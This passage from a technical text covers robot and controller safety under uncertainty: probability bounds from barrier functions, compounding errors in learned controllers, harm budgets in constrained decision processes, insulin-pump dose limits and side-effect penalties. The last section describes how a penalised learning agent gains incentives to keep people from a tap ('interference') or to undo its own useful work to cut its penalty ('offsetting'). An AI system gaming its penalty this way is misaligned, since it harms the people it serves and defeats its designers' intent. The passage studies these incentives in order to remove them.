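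*Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) adds a correction for this difference to the filter. The researchers simulated a four-legged robot on a path 7 metres long and 1 metre wide, with 50 runs for each of three controllers. The robot left the path less often and strayed less far with the corrected filter than with an ordinary filter or no filter.

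They turn the condition into a probability for *K* steps using Ville's inequality, a result about games of chance. Suppose a gambler starts with £10, can't go into debt, and plays games that are never in their favour on average. Their chance of ever reaching £100 is at most one in ten. If it were higher, a gambler who stopped at £100 would end up with more than £10 on average. A quantity like the gambler's money, whose next value is on average no higher than its present one, is called a supermartingale.

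The proof constructs such a quantity from *h*. Suppose *h* can never exceed some value *B*.

1. Define *W*k = α^(−*K*)*B* − α^(−*k*)*h*(*x*k), which rises as the machine gets closer to danger. For the first *K* steps, it can't be negative, because *h* is at most *B*.
2. By the barrier condition, the average of α^(−(*k*+1))*h*(*x*k+1) is at least α^(−*k*)*h*(*x*k). The average of *W* therefore doesn't rise from one step to the next.
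3. If the machine leaves the safe set, *h* is negative, so *W* is above α^(−*K*)*B*.
4. By Ville's inequality, the chance of this is at most the starting value of *W* divided by α^(−*K*)*B*.

Working out the division gives

$$P(\text{exit within } K \text{ steps}) \le 1 - \alpha^K\,\frac{h(x_0)}{B}$$

The method goes back to work by the mathematician Harold Kushner in the 1960s. In another version, the average of *h* may fall by up to a fixed amount *c* per step, and the bound becomes 1 − (*h*(*x*0) − *cK*)/*B*. This bound grows linearly with the number of steps, like the union bound. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, let the permitted change depend on the state as well, which gives a bound that is never worse and often better.

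These bounds are easy to calculate but often too high to be useful. With α = 0.99, the bound reaches 63 per cent after 100 steps, even for a machine that starts at the safest possible point. The formula contains no term for the size of the disturbances, so a drone has the same bound in a light breeze as in a gale, as long as the condition on the average holds.

### A tighter bound from Freedman's inequality

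Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, replace Ville's inequality with Freedman's, which takes the size of the disturbances into account. They make two further assumptions. In any step, *h* may fall below its expected value by at most *D*, and the variance of its next value, given the present state, is at most σ². In return, *h* no longer needs an upper limit. The bound is

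$$P(\text{exit within } K \text{ steps}) \le \left(\frac{v}{\ell+v}\right)^{\ell+v} e^{\ell}, \qquad \ell = \frac{\lambda}{D}, \quad v = \frac{\sigma^2 K}{D^2}$$

The margin λ is α^*K*·*h*(*x*0) for the first barrier condition and *h*(*x*0) − *cK* for the second. The quantity *v* measures how much randomness accumulates over the run.

Suppose *h* is a drone's distance in metres from a glass wall. The drone starts 5 metres away, in a hall where it can't be more than 10 metres from the wall. The controller keeps the average distance from shrinking, so *c* = 0, and a gust can push the drone at most 1 metre closer than expected in any step. The table gives the bounds for 100 steps, and its last column gives an estimate of the true chance if the gusts follow a normal distribution.

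| Standard deviation per step | Ville | Freedman | Estimated true chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 50% | 0.3% | under 0.0001% |
| 0.2 m | 50% | 10% | about 1% |
| 0.33 m | 50% | 37% | about 12% |

Freedman's bound is much better when the gusts are small, but it is still thousands of times too high in the first row. This is partly because it has to hold for every distribution with the same variance and largest gust, including ones with occasional hard pushes towards the wall.

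Cosner and colleagues prove that their bound is at least as low as Ville's whenever λ*D* is at least σ²*K* and λ is at most about *B* − 2.6*D*. The first two rows meet these conditions. The third doesn't, but Freedman's bound is still lower there. Ville's bound can be lower when the machine starts close to the safest possible point.

One test of the bound used a simple simulated system in which each step keeps 99 per cent of the state and adds a random disturbance of at most 1 in either direction. The test ran 1,000 simulations of up to 400 steps for each of three kinds of disturbance. The bound was always above the observed frequency of failure, as a valid bound should be, and was far less conservative than a worst-case guarantee. The fading-effect formula gives a worst-case displacement of 100 for this system, but the typical displacement is only about 4 when disturbances are spread evenly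 between −1 and 1.

In a second simulation, a two-legged robot walked around a circular obstacle at three steps a second. The researchers ran 5,000 trials with disturbances of different sizes. They used the robot's distance from the obstacle as *h*, which has no upper limit, so the older theorem doesn't apply. The bound fell smoothly as they made the disturbances smaller. They acknowledge that the bound may not be tight, and they left tests on a real robot for future work.

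### Why the guarantee covers a limited time

All these bounds cover a fixed number of steps, whereas the guarantees for safe sets hold forever. If the disturbances are unbounded, a guarantee that holds forever may be impossible.

Cosner and colleagues give the example of a system that must stay between −1 and 1. At each step, the controller chooses the next position, and then a normally distributed disturbance with a standard deviation of 1 shifts it. The best choice is always zero, but even then the system has about a 32 per cent chance of leaving the interval at each step. Its chance of staying inside for ten steps is about 2 per cent, and its chance of staying inside forever is zero.

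A better controller or smaller disturbances would only postpone the failure. As long as the chance of failure in each step stays above some fixed positive number, however small, the machine will fail eventually. If the disturbances are normally distributed and the safe set is bounded, failure is certain because one disturbance will eventually be large enough to push the machine out of the set in a single step.

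The total chance of harm can stay low over many steps if the risk per step shrinks over time. A robot that drives away from a cliff edge might halve its chance of falling with every step. By the union bound, its total chance of falling over unlimited time is then at most twice the chance in the first step.

Even if failure is certain eventually, it may be too remote to matter in practice. A machine that just meets the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour runs for 114,000 years on average before it fails. Real disturbances are also bounded, since no gust is infinitely strong. Engineers use the unbounded normal distribution because it is convenient and often fits ordinary errors well.

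Freedman's inequality can't be applied directly to normal disturbances, because they allow no limit *D* on a single fall. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura, 2025) instead applies Ville's inequality to a curved function of *h* rather than a straight-line one. With a suitable curve, the method also works for normal disturbances and for safe regions of unlimited size. In the first row of the drone example, using the square of the distance between *h* and its maximum lowers the bound from 50 to 26 per cent.

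### Probabilistic barrier functions

Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, put the probability into the check on each step. From every safe state, the controller must choose a command that meets the ordinary barrier condition with a probability of at least 1 − *p*:

$$P\big(h(x_{k+1}) \ge \alpha\, h(x_k)\big) \ge 1 - p$$

If the machine is safe now and the condition is met, it is safe after the next step. Its chance of staying safe for *K* steps is therefore at least (1 − *p*)^*K*. This is the formula for independent steps, but here the states can be strongly correlated. The proof only needs the limit *p* to hold from every safe state, whatever happened earlier. To keep the risk of a run below ε, the designer sets

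$$p \le 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^{1/K}$$

A limit of 1 per cent on the probability of harm over 20 steps allows about 0.05 per cent per step. The same limit over an hour at ten steps a second allows about 0.000028 per cent per step.

Since designers rarely know the full distribution of the disturbances, Mestres and colleagues derive four stricter conditions that need less information. They tested these conditions and the averaging method from 2023 on a simulated four-legged robot in a corridor 1 metre wide. A stricter condition can leave the filter with no permitted command when the disturbances are large. The third column gives the smallest standard deviation at which this happened.

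| Condition | What the designer needs | No permitted command from | Time per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov | average and an upper limit | 0.03 | 3.5 ms |
| Cantelli | average and variance | 0.16 | 3.8 ms |
| Hoeffding | 3,252 sampled disturbances and known ranges | 0.13 | 3.9 ms |
| Scenario | 113 sampled disturbances | 0.21 | 80 ms |
| Averaging method | average and variance | 0.25 | 3.5 ms |

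The averaging method handled the largest disturbances, but it was the only one of the five methods that didn't meet the required level of safety. The scenario method searches for a command that would have worked for all 113 sampled disturbances. This takes 80 milliseconds, which is fast enough for ten commands a second but too slow for Autoware's 33.

The guarantee in these simulations was very weak. With *p* = 0.1 and 20 steps, the robot has at least a 12 per cent chance of staying in the corridor. In 400 runs with each method, it left far less often than the guaranteed limit of 88 per cent. For the methods that use samples, the guarantee also depends on the samples being representative. Mestres and colleagues allowed a 1 per cent chance of a misleading sample at each step. By the union bound, the chance of at least one misleading sample over 20 steps is at most 20 per cent, so they can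 claim only 80 per cent confidence in the guarantee.

They then tested the Hoeffding condition on a real Unitree Go2, a dog-sized robot, which had to cross a 3-metre course with a slanted ramp covered in slippery plates. They first recorded 5,000 steps on the course to measure the disturbances. Without a filter, or with one that ignored the disturbances, the robot kept sliding out of the safe area. With the new filter, it stayed inside in four out of five runs. This is encouraging, but four successes in five runs are consistent with a true success rate from about 28 to over 99 per cent.

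### Learned controllers and compounding errors

Many robots learn by imitating a person, who steers the machine while a computer records what the person sees and does. Engineers can measure how often the learned controller disagrees with the person on these recordings. But this gives the controller's error rate only in situations the person got into.

A careful driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car getting back from half a metre off-centre. If a small mistake takes the learned controller that far, it is more likely to make another, which moves the car to a position even rarer in the recordings.

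The worst case is easy to calculate. Suppose a run has *T* steps, and the controller makes a mistake with probability ε in each step as long as it has made none before. After the first mistake, assume that every remaining step goes wrong. A first mistake at step *k* then causes at most *T* − *k* + 1 bad steps, including the mistake itself. The average number of bad steps is therefore at most

$$\varepsilon\,\big(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\big) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

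If one mistake can lead to others, the upper bound on the average number of bad steps grows with the square of the length of the run. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published a bound of this kind in 2010. With an error rate of one in 100,000 steps, a run of 1,000 steps has up to 5 bad steps on average, compared with 0.01 if every mistake stayed isolated. A run ten times as long has up to 500, compared with 0.1.

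The standard remedy is to teach the controller how to recover. In DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", engineers let the learned controller drive and ask the person what they would have done in each situation it reaches. They add these answers to the training data, retrain the controller, and repeat. If a competent driver can always recover from a single mistake with at most *u* bad steps, the average number of bad steps is roughly ε*Tu*, which grows only in proportion to the length of the run. With *u* = 20 and the same error rate, now measured in situations that the controller itself gets into, a run of 10,000 steps has about 2 bad steps instead of up to 500.

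The drawback is that someone has to let a half-trained controller make mistakes. For a car, this requires a simulator or a driver ready to take over.

Another approach is to make fewer decisions. Many recent robot controllers produce a short sequence of commands for each observation. If each sequence has 50 commands, a run of 1,000 steps needs only 20 decisions. At the same error rate per decision, the quadratic bound becomes about 48 times smaller. But a sequence is harder to get right than a single command, and the robot can't react to an unexpected event until the sequence ends.

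Mistakes don't always compound as badly as the bound allows. If a robot pushes a box into a corner, the walls correct small errors in direction, so the effect of each mistake fades. But when it stacks cups, a crooked cup makes the next one more likely to fall. The fading-effect test can help engineers distinguish these two kinds of task, provided they apply it to the robot and its learned controller together.

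An error rate measured on recordings of a person operating the machine can't be used as *p* in the formula (1 − *p*)^*K*, because *p* must be an upper limit on the error rate in every safe state. A controller that errs once in 100,000 steps in the middle of the lane might err once in ten when it is half a metre off-centre, and the guarantee would have to use the higher rate. A safety filter with a probabilistic barrier condition avoids this problem because it checks every command, whichever controller proposed it. The designer must still establish *p* for the disturbances and the model of the machine, but not for the learned controller.

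## Setting a harm budget for a whole run

A bound on the probability of failure doesn't distinguish a scratched door from a broken arm, and it doesn't limit what happens after the first failure. An engineer can instead give the machine a harm budget, which caps the total harm over a run. The cap may apply to every run or only to the average over many runs, in which case a single run can exceed it.

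### The constrained Markov decision process

Researchers usually state the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. The ordinary version, without constraints, describes a series of decisions under uncertainty. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step, such as a point for each parcel delivered. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest average total reward. The constrained version adds a cost *c*k for each step, which measures harm, and a budget *C*:

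$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_k\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k c_k\right] \le C$$

Here 𝔼 means the average over all runs the policy could produce. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight.

This form is popular partly because it is easy to solve. If the designer knows all the probabilities, standard optimization software can find a best policy that depends only on the present state. But both the averaging and the discounting can hide serious harm.

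Suppose the budget allows an average harm of 1 per run. A policy that causes no harm in 99 per cent of runs and a harm of 100 in the other 1 per cent meets the budget, because its average harm is 0.01 × 100 = 1. A policy that causes a harm of 1 in every run also meets the budget. If 1 is a scratched door and 100 is a broken arm, few people would consider the two policies equally safe.

An average budget gives some protection against large harms. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a run causes a harm of *h* or more is at most *C*/*h*, as long as harm is never negative. With a budget of 1, the chance of a harm of 100 is at most 1 per cent, and the first policy reaches that limit. To guarantee that the chance is at most one in a million, the designer would have to cut the budget to 0.0001, and the machine could then scratch a door only once in 10,000 runs on average. An average suits a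 company that pays for the scratches of a large fleet, but it does little for a person whose arm the machine breaks.

Discounting gives little weight to harm that comes late. With γ = 0.99, harm at step 500 has a weight of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066. A harm of 100 at that step counts as 0.66, which is within a budget of 1. A harm of 1 at every step from step 500 onwards, without end, also adds up to 0.66. Step 500 comes 50 seconds into the run at ten steps a second, and half a second into it at the Franka arm's 1,000 commands a second.

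Designers discount because it keeps an endless sum finite and helps learning algorithms converge. Discounting makes some sense for rewards, since a parcel delivered sooner is worth more, but a broken arm in a minute is about as bad as one now. If runs have a definite end, the designer can leave harm undiscounted. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MDPO*, train robot hands with a discount factor of 0.998, which gives harm at step 500 a weight of 37 per cent. Their formal constraint uses the discounted total, but during training they check the undiscounted sum for each run, which is stricter.

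### Making the remaining budget part of the state

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, replace the average with a cap on every run. In their version, each step causes either one unit of damage or none, and the total must stay within the budget with probability 1. The controller keeps track of the remaining budget *b*, which starts at *C* and falls with each unit of damage *D*:

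$$b_{k+1} = b_k - D_{k+1}, \qquad b_0 = C$$

When a harm budget covers a whole run, the ordinary state is provably not enough for choosing the best action. Suppose a controller can go left, which earns one point and causes one unit of damage, or right, which ends the run. With a budget of 5, the best plan is to go left five times and then right. But the state is the same each time, so a controller without memory can't tell the fifth time from the sixth. The only memoryless policy that is certain to stay within the budget always goes right and earns nothing. *SCPO* (2023) gives a similar example with ten steps and a cap of 5, in which a controller that can't see its running total has to guess when to stop. Adding the remaining budget to the state solves the problem.

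The controller also has to know how much budget each action might need, including everything that might follow. Castellano and colleagues calculate this minimal budget *m* for an action *a* in a state *s* by working backwards:

$$m(s,a) = \max_{s'}\Big[D(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} m(s',a')\Big]$$

*D*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is 1 if moving to the next state *s*′ could cause damage, and 0 otherwise. The maximum covers every next state that could occur, so the controller plans for the worst case. The minimum reflects the assumption that the controller then chooses the action that needs the smallest budget. An action is permitted only if its minimal budget is no larger than the remaining budget.

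Suppose a warehouse robot must make four deliveries and then return to its charger, with a budget of three scrapes. For each delivery it can take a shortcut, which may cause one scrape, or a longer route, which never does. The doorway to the charger is narrow and may also cause one scrape, so the robot needs a budget of 1 to go through it. The robot needs 0 + 1 = 1 to take the long route, because it must still go through the doorway afterwards, and 1 + 1 = 2 to take the shortcut.

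| Stage | Budget before | Short cut permitted? | What happens | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery 1 | 3 | yes | short cut, scrape | 2 |
| Delivery 2 | 2 | yes | short cut, no scrape | 2 |
| Delivery 3 | 2 | yes | short cut, scrape | 1 |
| Delivery 4 | 1 | no | long route | 1 |
| Doorway | 1 | – | scrape | 0 |

The robot can't take the short cut on the fourth delivery because it needs the last unit of its budget for the doorway, even though the short cut is no more dangerous than it was on the first. A check that compared only the next step's possible damage with the remaining budget would have allowed the short cut, and the robot could have been stuck outside the doorway with no budget left.

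These combinations of state and remaining budget form a safe set, so the induction argument applies and the total harm stays within the cap however long the run is. The delivery robot follows the same kind of rule when it turns back while it still has enough charge to get home.

### What the experiments on strict budgets found

Castellano and colleagues compared the two kinds of budget on the left-or-right example. Their policy for the strict budget of 5 causes exactly five units of damage in every run. The usual memoryless policy for an average budget of *C* goes left with probability *C*/(1 + *C*) each time, which is 5/6 for a budget of 5. With that budget, it causes no damage in 17 per cent of runs, more than five units in 33 per cent, and 20 or more in 2.6 per cent.

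Both policies earn five points on average, so the strict budget doesn't lower the average score here. It can lower it when damage is uncertain. For example, the warehouse robot took the long way on its last delivery to save budget for a scrape that might never have happened.

The calculation depends on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. Castellano and colleagues show that a controller can therefore learn the minimal budgets by trying each action in each state often enough to see every possible outcome. With 100 states, 4 actions and no outcome rarer than 1 in 100, their formula gives about 1,430 tries of each action in each state, or 570,000 in all, for 95 per cent confidence. If the rarest outcome is one in a million, the total rises to about 5.7 billion. The method is quick when damage is common, but impractical for rare kinds of damage unless the designer already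 knows about them.

Ignoring probabilities also makes the budget grow with the length of the run if every step has some chance of damage, however small, because every step then needs a unit of budget. Normally distributed gusts, for example, have no upper limit, so a drone's designer has to assume one or settle for a guarantee that holds only with some probability.

Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) started with the strictest case, a budget of zero, in *Assured RL*. Their algorithm first assumes that every action is safe. It rules out any action that causes damage, and later any action that can lead to a state where every action is ruled out. A controller that learns this way has to cause some damage to find out which actions are dangerous.

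*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) bounds the harm a controller does while learning which actions are unsafe. In the simplest case, the controller chooses repeatedly from a list of options and drops an option the first time it causes damage, so each unsafe option causes damage at most once. If one option causes damage in 1 of 10 uses and another in 1 of 100, the controller will on average use them at most 10 + 100 = 110 times before it has dropped both. This may be acceptable if the damage is a scrape, but even one injury is too many, so when injuries are possible the learning has to take place in a simulator.

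### Budgets when outcomes are uncertain

A strict budget must hold even if every action has its worst outcome. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) proposes a less cautious rule, under which the controller may take an action only if the estimated future harm fits within the remaining budget. The estimate is the lowest average harm that the controller can achieve after that action. It doesn't depend on the rewards, so a designer can calculate it first and then train the controller to maximize reward using only the permitted actions.

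If every action has a single certain outcome, the controller can subtract each action's harm from the budget as it occurs. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that this keeps the total within the budget. Their total is discounted, however, so the controller must also divide the remaining budget by the discount factor γ after each step. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 10 grows to 27 after 100 steps without harm, and to over 1,500 after 500.

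With uncertain outcomes, exact subtraction can leave the controller with no permitted action. Suppose the budget is 1, there is no discounting, and an action leads with equal probability to a state from which the rest of the run causes no harm or to one from which it causes at least 2 units. The average harm can be as low as 1, so the controller may take the action. If it reaches the harmful state, it needs a budget of 2 but has only 1. Brahmanage and Kumar solve this by resetting the budget to what the new state requires, plus any margin left over before. In the example, the budget becomes 0 in the harmless state and 2 in the harmful one.

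The controller now always has a permitted action, and average harm stays within the original budget. A single run can still exceed that budget, because the allowance grows after bad luck. As before, the guarantee covers only the average, so a policy that causes a harm of 100 in 1 per cent of runs could satisfy it.

The method kept average harm within the limit on all 38 simulated tasks. On 16 of them, it got the highest reward of any method that stayed within the limit, though methods that broke the limit sometimes got more. On one task, in which a simulated robot had to press buttons, average harm was 0.79 of the limit with a spread of 2.10. Harm scores can't be negative, so at least one of the results behind that average must have been more than five times the limit.

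They also trained a controller to steer ships through the Singapore Strait, using about two years of recorded traffic. Coming within 555 metres of another vessel counted as harm. The controller came that close in 26 per cent of simulated runs through the busiest traffic, compared with 30 per cent for the human captains on the same routes. It reached its destination 88 per cent of the time. One rival method had close encounters in only 11 per cent of runs but never reached its destination. The other ships in the simulation followed their recorded paths whatever the controller did, whereas real captains would have reacted.

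### When a per-step limit also limits the total

If the harm of every step is at most *L*, the discounted total is at most

$$L\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{L}{1-\gamma}$$

A per-step limit therefore guarantees the total budget *C* if

$$L \le (1-\gamma)\,C$$

This is the fading-effect formula with γ in place of *a*. Unlike a motor's heat, discounted harm fades only in the calculation. If the harm is permanent and the run has *N* steps, the condition is *L* ≤ *C*/*N*.

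Zhou and colleagues prove the discounted version for robot hands that must respect both a total harm budget and a per-step limit. Harm in their tasks includes bending joints too far and putting fingers into unsafe positions. They set the total budget at 35 and the per-step limit at 1. With γ = 0.998, the per-step limit would have to be 0.07 or lower to keep the total within budget on its own. At a limit of 1, the discounted total could reach 500, about 14 times the budget, so their controller needs both limits.

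Tightening the per-step limit to 0.07 would remove the need for a separate budget, but the hand could do much less. A difficult grasp that causes a harm of 1 in each of ten steps uses at most 10 of the 35 units in the budget, yet it breaks the tighter limit ten times. The restriction is more severe when damage comes in whole units, such as scrapes. A budget of three scrapes over an hour at ten steps a second gives a per-step limit of 0.00008 scrapes, so the robot is not allowed to scrape anything.

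The total budget doesn't replace the per-step limit either, because a budget of 35 would allow a harm of 35 in a single step. When Zhou and colleagues trained the hand on two simulated tasks with only the total budget, it kept to the budget but exceeded the per-step limit more often, since short violations add little to the total. With only the per-step limit, it had fewer violations but improved at the task more slowly and less steadily. The limit was 1 in this comparison. Tightening it to 0.07 would probably hinder learning more, but the comparison didn't test that.

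To train for both limits at once, Zhou and colleagues turn the per-step limit into a total. The controller tracks the highest harm of any step so far and adds up only the increases in that value. If four steps cause harms of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, the increases are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.2. They add up to 0.7, the highest harm of any step, so a cap on this sum caps every step. The worst 5 per cent of runs can still exceed the cap, because the training adjusts to the 95th percentile. Across five simulated tasks, the total generally stayed below or close to the budget. They also ran the grasping task on a real arm and hand, but give no harm figures for that test.

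*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) studies limits on the average harm of each action. Its measure of violation adds up every excess over the limit, and steps below the limit don't offset that excess. If the limit is 0.5 and two steps have average harms of 0.9 and 0.1, a total budget of 1 would accept the run, but by this measure the controller has exceeded the limit by 0.4. This measure suits harms that can't be made up for later, such as pressing too hard on someone's hand.

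Their per-step limit also takes later steps into account. Working backwards from the end of the run, they allow an action only if its harm is within the limit and every state it might lead to has at least one allowed action. The controller has to learn which actions are allowed, and it exceeds the limit while learning. They prove that the total excess grows roughly with the square root of the number of runs, so a hundred times as many runs produce about ten times the excess. The actions that take longest to rule out do little harm themselves but occasionally lead to a state with no allowed action. If that happens once in 10,000 tries, the controller needs on the order of 10,000 tries to discover it.

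### Insulin on board

Insulin pumps for people with type 1 diabetes already use a budget of this kind. People with this condition make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the cells. A closed-loop system measures glucose with a sensor, calculates a dose and delivers it through a pump. *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints* warns that too much insulin can lower glucose enough to cause a coma or death.

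Injected insulin takes hours to finish working. Glucose is still high soon after a dose, so a controller that uses only the current reading will give another dose, and then another. Each dose may be reasonable by itself, but the total can be dangerous. To prevent this, the system estimates how much insulin from earlier doses is still active, called the insulin on board, and subtracts it from the next dose.

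*Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy* gives a typical formula. The insulin required is the difference between the glucose reading and its target, divided by a correction factor, which is how far one unit of insulin lowers that person's glucose. The largest permitted dose is

$$u_{\max} = \text{insulin required} - \text{insulin on board} + \text{background dose}$$

If the insulin on board already covers the requirement, the pump may give no more than the background dose. The controller estimates the insulin on board from the record of past doses and a curve of how insulin wears off. It also caps each individual dose.

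Suppose someone's glucose is 250 milligrams per decilitre, the target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers it by 40. The pump delivers 140/40 = 3.5 units. Half an hour later the reading is still 240, and correcting that would take another 3.25 units. If 3 units of the first dose are still active, the pump subtracts them and may give only 0.25 on top of the background dose. Without the subtraction, the person would have received 6.75 units, enough to lower their glucose by 270, more than the 250 they started with.

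Designers limit insulin on board in different ways. *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas* describes a layer that multiplies each proposed dose by a number between 0 and 1 to keep insulin on board below a limit that depends on whether the person has announced a meal. *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems* describes a layer that raises the controller's glucose target when estimated insulin on board gets too close to the limit, which suspends delivery. According to *Coming of age*, a review of closed-loop systems, many algorithms limit insulin on board or the rate of delivery, or stop the pump when glucose is low or falling.

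Sue Brown and colleagues published the best-known trial of a complete system in 2019, a six-month study of 168 people with type 1 diabetes. The closed-loop group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61 to 71 per cent, while the comparison group, who used a pump and a sensor without automatic control, stayed at 59 per cent. The closed-loop group also spent slightly less time with low glucose, and nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose. The results show that a controller can improve glucose control while limiting insulin on board, but the trial tested the whole system, so it can't isolate how much of the benefit came from that limit.

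The budget's reliability depends on the estimate of insulin on board. That estimate uses a curve for typical absorption, but a real person absorbs insulin faster on some days than on others. The formula also depends on the glucose sensor. If the sensor sticks at 250, the insulin on board never exceeds 3.5 units, but the pump keeps replacing insulin as it wears off. Either the pump or the person would then have to detect the fault.

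### Choosing the unit, the size and the reset

The budget's unit determines which harms the controller treats as equal. If every harm counts as 1, the controller can accept a crushed foot in place of a scratched shelf. Weighting harms by severity helps, but enough scratches still count as much as a crushed foot. Separate budgets are usually better for harms that nobody would trade for one another, and Brahmanage and Kumar show how to extend their method to several budgets at once. The warehouse robot's budgets could allow three scrapes per shift and no contact with people.

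For some harms, nobody knows how large the budget should be. No experiment has established how many permitted bumps a forearm can take in a shift, so a budget for bumps would be a guess. A cautious guess can still be useful. ISO's draft limits for contacts that happen at most once a day per person amount to a daily budget of one contact per person.

The budget should be at least the minimal budget, because no policy is certain to finish the task within a smaller one. Above that minimum, the owner should choose the budget according to how much harm they will tolerate. A controller can work with different budgets without retraining if it is designed to. *Saute RL* (2022) treats the starting budget as part of the state, so an operator could give the same robot a smaller budget on a day when visitors are in the building. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) adjusts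 the budget during training to reduce violations while the controller is still learning.

The calculation is harder when the harm from each step isn't a whole number. If each of 20 steps can add one of two amounts of harm, there can be about a million possible totals, and the controller would need a rule for each. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) credits McMahan and Zhu (2024) with proving how hard such problems can be and finding approximate solutions. A simple approximation rounds the harm from each step up to the next hundredth. Over 1,000 steps, the controller then overestimates the total harm by at most 10 and never underestimates it.

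The budget should recover only as fast as the harm does. A limit based on insulin on board does this, because the allowance returns as the insulin wears off. MCAS did not, since briefly pressing the trim switch restored its full allowance while the stabilizer was still out of place. Scrapes on a shelf remain after the shift ends, so a robot allowed three new scrapes per shift can cause 750 in a year of 250 shifts. If the owner would tolerate only 50, the robot needs an annual budget as well. Restarting the software shouldn't refill either budget. A controller that replans at every step must give each new plan only what remains of the budget, and the same applies to the permitted risk in risk allocation.

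The count has to include harm that the machine didn't detect. A robot without a sensor on its rear corner will never count scrapes there. Where detection is poor, the designer can subtract a unit from the budget every time the robot takes the short cut, whether or not it registers a scrape, and accept that the budget will run out sooner.

### The objection that a budget permits harm

A budget of five units of damage can act as permission to cause all five. In the left-or-right experiment, the best policy used all five units in every run, because each one earned a point and unused units earned nothing. The warehouse robot would likewise have no reason to avoid the short cut on its first delivery, even if the short cut saved only a second.

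The designer can discourage this by also subtracting a penalty for harm from the reward. Suppose the short cut saves one minute and causes a scrape half the time, and the designer sets the penalty for a scrape at five minutes. The average penalty is then two and a half minutes, so the robot takes the long way even with a full budget. It would still take a short cut that saved ten minutes, as long as the budget allowed it. The penalty alone wouldn't be enough, because a robot with many such short cuts could cause any number of scrapes.

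The objection is weaker when the budgeted quantity does some good, as insulin does, and stronger when the harm falls on someone who gains nothing from the task. The budget for injuries to bystanders should be zero whenever the task can be done without injuring them. If the minimal budget is above zero, it can't. The warehouse robot's minimal budget is one scrape because the doorway is narrow, and the owner could reduce it to zero by widening the doorway.

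## Measuring the impact of an action against a baseline

A harm budget for scrapes works only because someone has classed scrapes as harmful and decided how much each one counts against the budget. Nobody can do this for everything a robot might break, spill or use up on the way to its goal. Researchers call such damage a side effect, and some have tried to discourage side effects in general by penalising a machine for changing its surroundings more than its task requires.

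Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain the aim with two examples. A robot told to cross a room as fast as possible will knock over a vase in its path, and a robot told to make an omelette will break eggs. Neither can undo what it did, but only the omelette required any breakage. A strict rule against irreversible changes would protect the vase and forbid the omelette, so they subtract a penalty from the reward *r* at each step instead:

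$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

The actual state is *s*, and *s*′ is the baseline state the designer compares it with. The function *d* measures how far apart they are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase, but not the reward for making the omelette.

### Three baselines for a water tank

Suppose a robot that washes floors takes 1 per cent of the water left in a 1,000-litre tank at each step. It takes 10 litres in the first step, 9.9 in the second, and so on. After 100 steps, 1,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 366 litres remain, so about 63 per cent of the water is gone. People then draw another 100 litres for themselves, which leaves 266. The impact of the robot depends on the baseline:

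| Baseline | Water in the baseline | Measured impact |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | 1,000 litres | 734 litres |
| The robot never having acted | 900 litres | 634 litres |
| The robot not taking its latest action | 269.7 litres | 3.7 litres |

The starting state is the easiest baseline to record, but using it counts the 100 litres that people drew as part of the robot's impact. A robot penalised for that water has an incentive to keep people away from the tap. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference.

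Against the latest-action baseline, no step has an impact above 10 litres, so a limit of 10 litres per step would allow all 100 steps. The baseline falls with the water level because the water the robot has already taken counts as part of the normal state. MCAS had the same flaw, since it added each movement to the stabilizer position left by the previous one.

Only the middle row gives the robot's true share of the impact. It isn't the obvious choice, though, because using it sometimes rewards the robot for undoing its own work.

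### Undoing useful work

Suppose the tank has a leak and the robot's task is to plug it. If the robot had never acted, the tank would be empty, so a full tank counts as a large impact. Once the robot has collected its reward for plugging the leak, it can reduce the penalty by letting the water out, which researchers call offsetting.

Krakovna and colleagues ran a test with a vase on a conveyor belt that breaks if it reaches the end of the belt. The program gets 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and the run lasts 20 steps. Suppose the program loses one point for every step in which the vase differs from the baseline, where it is broken. A program that rescues the vase with 18 steps left and leaves it alone scores 50 − 18 = 32. If it puts the vase back on the belt after two steps, it scores almost 48.

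The latest-action baseline removes this incentive. It penalises each change once, when the program receives the reward for it, so reversing the change later does not reduce the penalty.

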